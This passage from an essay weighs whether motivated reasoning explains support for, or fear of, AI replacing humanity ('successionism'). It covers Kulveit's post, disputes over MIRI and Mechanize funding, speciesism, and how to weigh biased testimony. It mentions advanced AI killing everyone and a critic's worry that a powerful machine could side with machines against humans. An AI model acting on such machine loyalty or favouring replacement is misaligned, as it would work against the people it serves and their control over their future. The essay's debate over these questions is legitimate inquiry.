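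Another objection, from a reader, appealed to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to the truth. Kulveit's explanation barely allows for people who reached successionism by such a process. The reader argued that explaining every belief by the tension it relieves would undermine almost all beliefs. The reader granted that relief might be part of the explanation but thought that reasoning about value and consciousness played a substantial role for most people.

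Kulveit replied that he didn't want to explain every belief this way. People stop at red lights because the rule is useful, and that needs no deeper theory. He thinks the spread of successionism does need explaining, because the view doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate, and he doesn't think good arguments explain it. In his view, ethics, the theory of value and forecasting the distant future are so hard that someone can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and people without much philosophical discipline will settle on the reasons that fit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he had in mind.

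Much of this is true, but it isn't enough to support Kulveit's conclusion. Shiller's paper shows that at least one philosopher has defended something similar in print, and experiments on trolley problems suggest that philosophical training does little to prevent rationalization anyway. More importantly, if there are plausible arguments for almost any position, there are also plausible arguments for keeping humans in control. Kulveit's appendix includes the claim that replacement would betray earlier generations who struggled and sacrificed. A reader who already dislikes successionism will find that moving, and might accept it as uncritically as an AI builder accepts talk of "mind children".

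The difficulty of the subject does support another of Kulveit's points, that people alive today are badly placed to make a permanent decision for everyone who might come after them. If humanity keeps control, it can still choose to hand it over later, but it can't take control back once it is extinct. But this is only a reason to wait, and someone could accept it while suspecting that AI replacement would be good in the end. One reader who was otherwise sympathetic to AI noted that waiting is also risky, because it leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers such as nuclear war.

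### Who profits from believing in doom

Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize wrote an essay criticizing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. One commenter on a forum for effective altruists dismissed the essay as motivated reasoning by people with a fortune at stake. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the donations behind those salaries would probably stop if the two men announced that the danger was very low. This second commenter didn't think money had swayed either side, and made the comparison to show how easily anyone can make the accusation.

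Others thought the comparison unfair. One pointed out that comparable researchers at AI companies could earn as much or more, counting shares, and that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Someone else answered that these salaries were still enormous compared with those in almost any other charity or research job. Both points seem right. The risk of bias depends on how much a person would lose by changing their mind, and Soares, a former software engineer at Google and Microsoft, could probably earn a good living elsewhere.

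Barnett said the idea that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views was very weak, and conceded that the charge was more plausible against himself. But he said he had argued against fears of AI for years and, as far as he remembered, had no plan to start an AI company until very shortly before he did. If his memory is right, it strengthens the evidence from the dates of his posts. He added that he could have kept quiet, and that friends and colleagues influence people's opinions far more than money does. A commenter replied that this mainly showed he wasn't lying. People who are deceiving themselves will also give up a lot to keep a consistent story about who they are.

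Yudkowsky joined the discussion and described a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary. He understood it to be partly meant to give him enough savings to feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice and kept his job. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for a rapid push towards advanced AI, that making such AI safe might be a problem. More recently, MIRI turned from technical research to public warnings. This is decent evidence that his donors tolerate surprises. But both changes reflected greater alarm, so we can't infer from them what would happen to MIRI's funding if he decided that everything would be fine.

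A belief in doom could also attract people for reasons other than money. A commenter on Kulveit's post mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of its appeal is the feeling of having a secret insight with enormous stakes. That may well describe some people, but it would be a strange explanation of Yoshua Bengio, who had prestige before he was worried and found the worry painful.

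### Favouring one's own species

These accusations are mostly about forecasts. People who reject AI replacement as a bad outcome may have other motives, and nearly everyone has at least one, since replacement might kill them and their children. They may also hate the idea of becoming obsolete, or prefer their own kind, which successionists call speciesism. A critic of Kulveit's post warned that human chauvinism could easily lead to AI chauvinism, because a powerful machine could adopt the same rule and side with machines.

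Wanting to live may not be a bias. If a family objects to being evicted, we don't ignore the objection because they stand to lose their home, since that loss is part of what would be wrong with the eviction. Similarly, people's wish to survive is part of what makes extinction bad, so someone who opposes extinction partly because of that wish is responding to something relevant. The wish would be a bias if it made them too sure that machines can't be conscious, because whether a machine feels anything doesn't depend on what people want.

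Loyalty to the species is harder to classify. If it is a prejudice, it shouldn't affect our judgment of AI replacement, but if it is more like a parent's loyalty to a child, it may be a good reason to prefer humans. To decide which it is, we have to take a position on the moral question that the debunking argument was supposed to help with. By contrast, successionists and their opponents can agree that an engineer's salary has no bearing on whether humanity's end would be good. The second premise of the debunking argument is therefore easier to defend when the argument targets a paid builder than when it targets an ordinary person who prefers humans, although the first premise may be easier to prove for the ordinary person.

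### Whether the accusations cancel out

If both sides have motives, the testimony of both is less reliable. We can't ignore the motives just because both sides have them, since one side's bias doesn't correct the other's.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a disinterested expert has a 75% chance of saying AI successors will be conscious if that is true, and a 25% chance if it is false. Hearing her say it should triple our odds. A builder who needs the belief might have a 90% chance of saying it if it is true and a 75% chance if it is false, so hearing it from him should raise our odds by only a fifth. Likewise, a critic whose reputation depends on the opposite answer should move us only slightly the other way. After listening to both, we should be about where we started, and we will have to rely mostly on the arguments.

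On the same numbers, surprising testimony is stronger evidence. The builder would deny that successors will be conscious 25% of the time if they won't be and only 10% of the time if they will, so his denial should multiply the odds that they won't be by two and a half. Jacob Coxon's warning carried weight for a similar reason, and so would an announcement by MIRI that the danger had passed.

When each side accuses the other of self-serving motives, the accusations cancel out only if the motives are equally strong and the people equally well informed, and there is no reason to expect that. Testimony from a founder with a billion dollars at stake deserves less weight than testimony from a researcher who could earn the same salary elsewhere. Testimony from someone who has spent 20 years on both sides of the question deserves more weight than testimony from a newcomer to either side. Everyone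 with a stake should therefore be somewhat less confident than they feel, by different amounts, but should stay firm on points where the evidence is clear enough for a neutral person to check.

### What to do about a proven motive

If good studies showed that working on AI makes people accept replacement, the least controversial response would be to give less weight to AI builders' endorsements of it. A letter from 500 builders saying that humanity should welcome its successors would then be weak evidence that it should, but any argument in the letter would be as strong as before.

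Governments or journals could also require people who argue for AI replacement to disclose their shares and employers, as medical journals do for authors with ties to drug companies. This takes little effort and seems fair, provided it applies to safety organisations too. But disclosure didn't help in a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't allow for it enough. Disclosure forms also wouldn't reveal motives such as pride or despair.

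Reducing the stake may work better than disclosing it. The gift to Yudkowsky was an attempt to do this for one person. An AI company could do something similar by letting researchers keep their shares if they resign and say publicly that the work should stop. Cash would be better, since shares would still tie their wealth to the company's success. But researchers who changed their minds would at least not lose their jobs and their shares at the same time.

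The most important step would be to keep interested parties from deciding alone. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear a case against it, even if nobody has shown that the shares affected the judge's thinking. By the same standard, AI companies shouldn't make a decision about humanity's future alone, whether or not their builders are rationalizing. Builders should still give evidence, because they know more about the systems than anyone else, and a panel that didn't hear from them could easily make a worse decision.

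A successionist could object that this leaves humans as judges in their own case, with nobody to speak for the machines. This objection is serious if conscious AI systems already exist by then, and somebody should represent their interests. It is weaker for minds that nobody has created yet, since most people think we don't wrong a merely possible being by failing to bring it into existence. Some utilitarians disagree. Proof that every builder was rationalizing wouldn't settle that dispute or show that AI replacement is bad.
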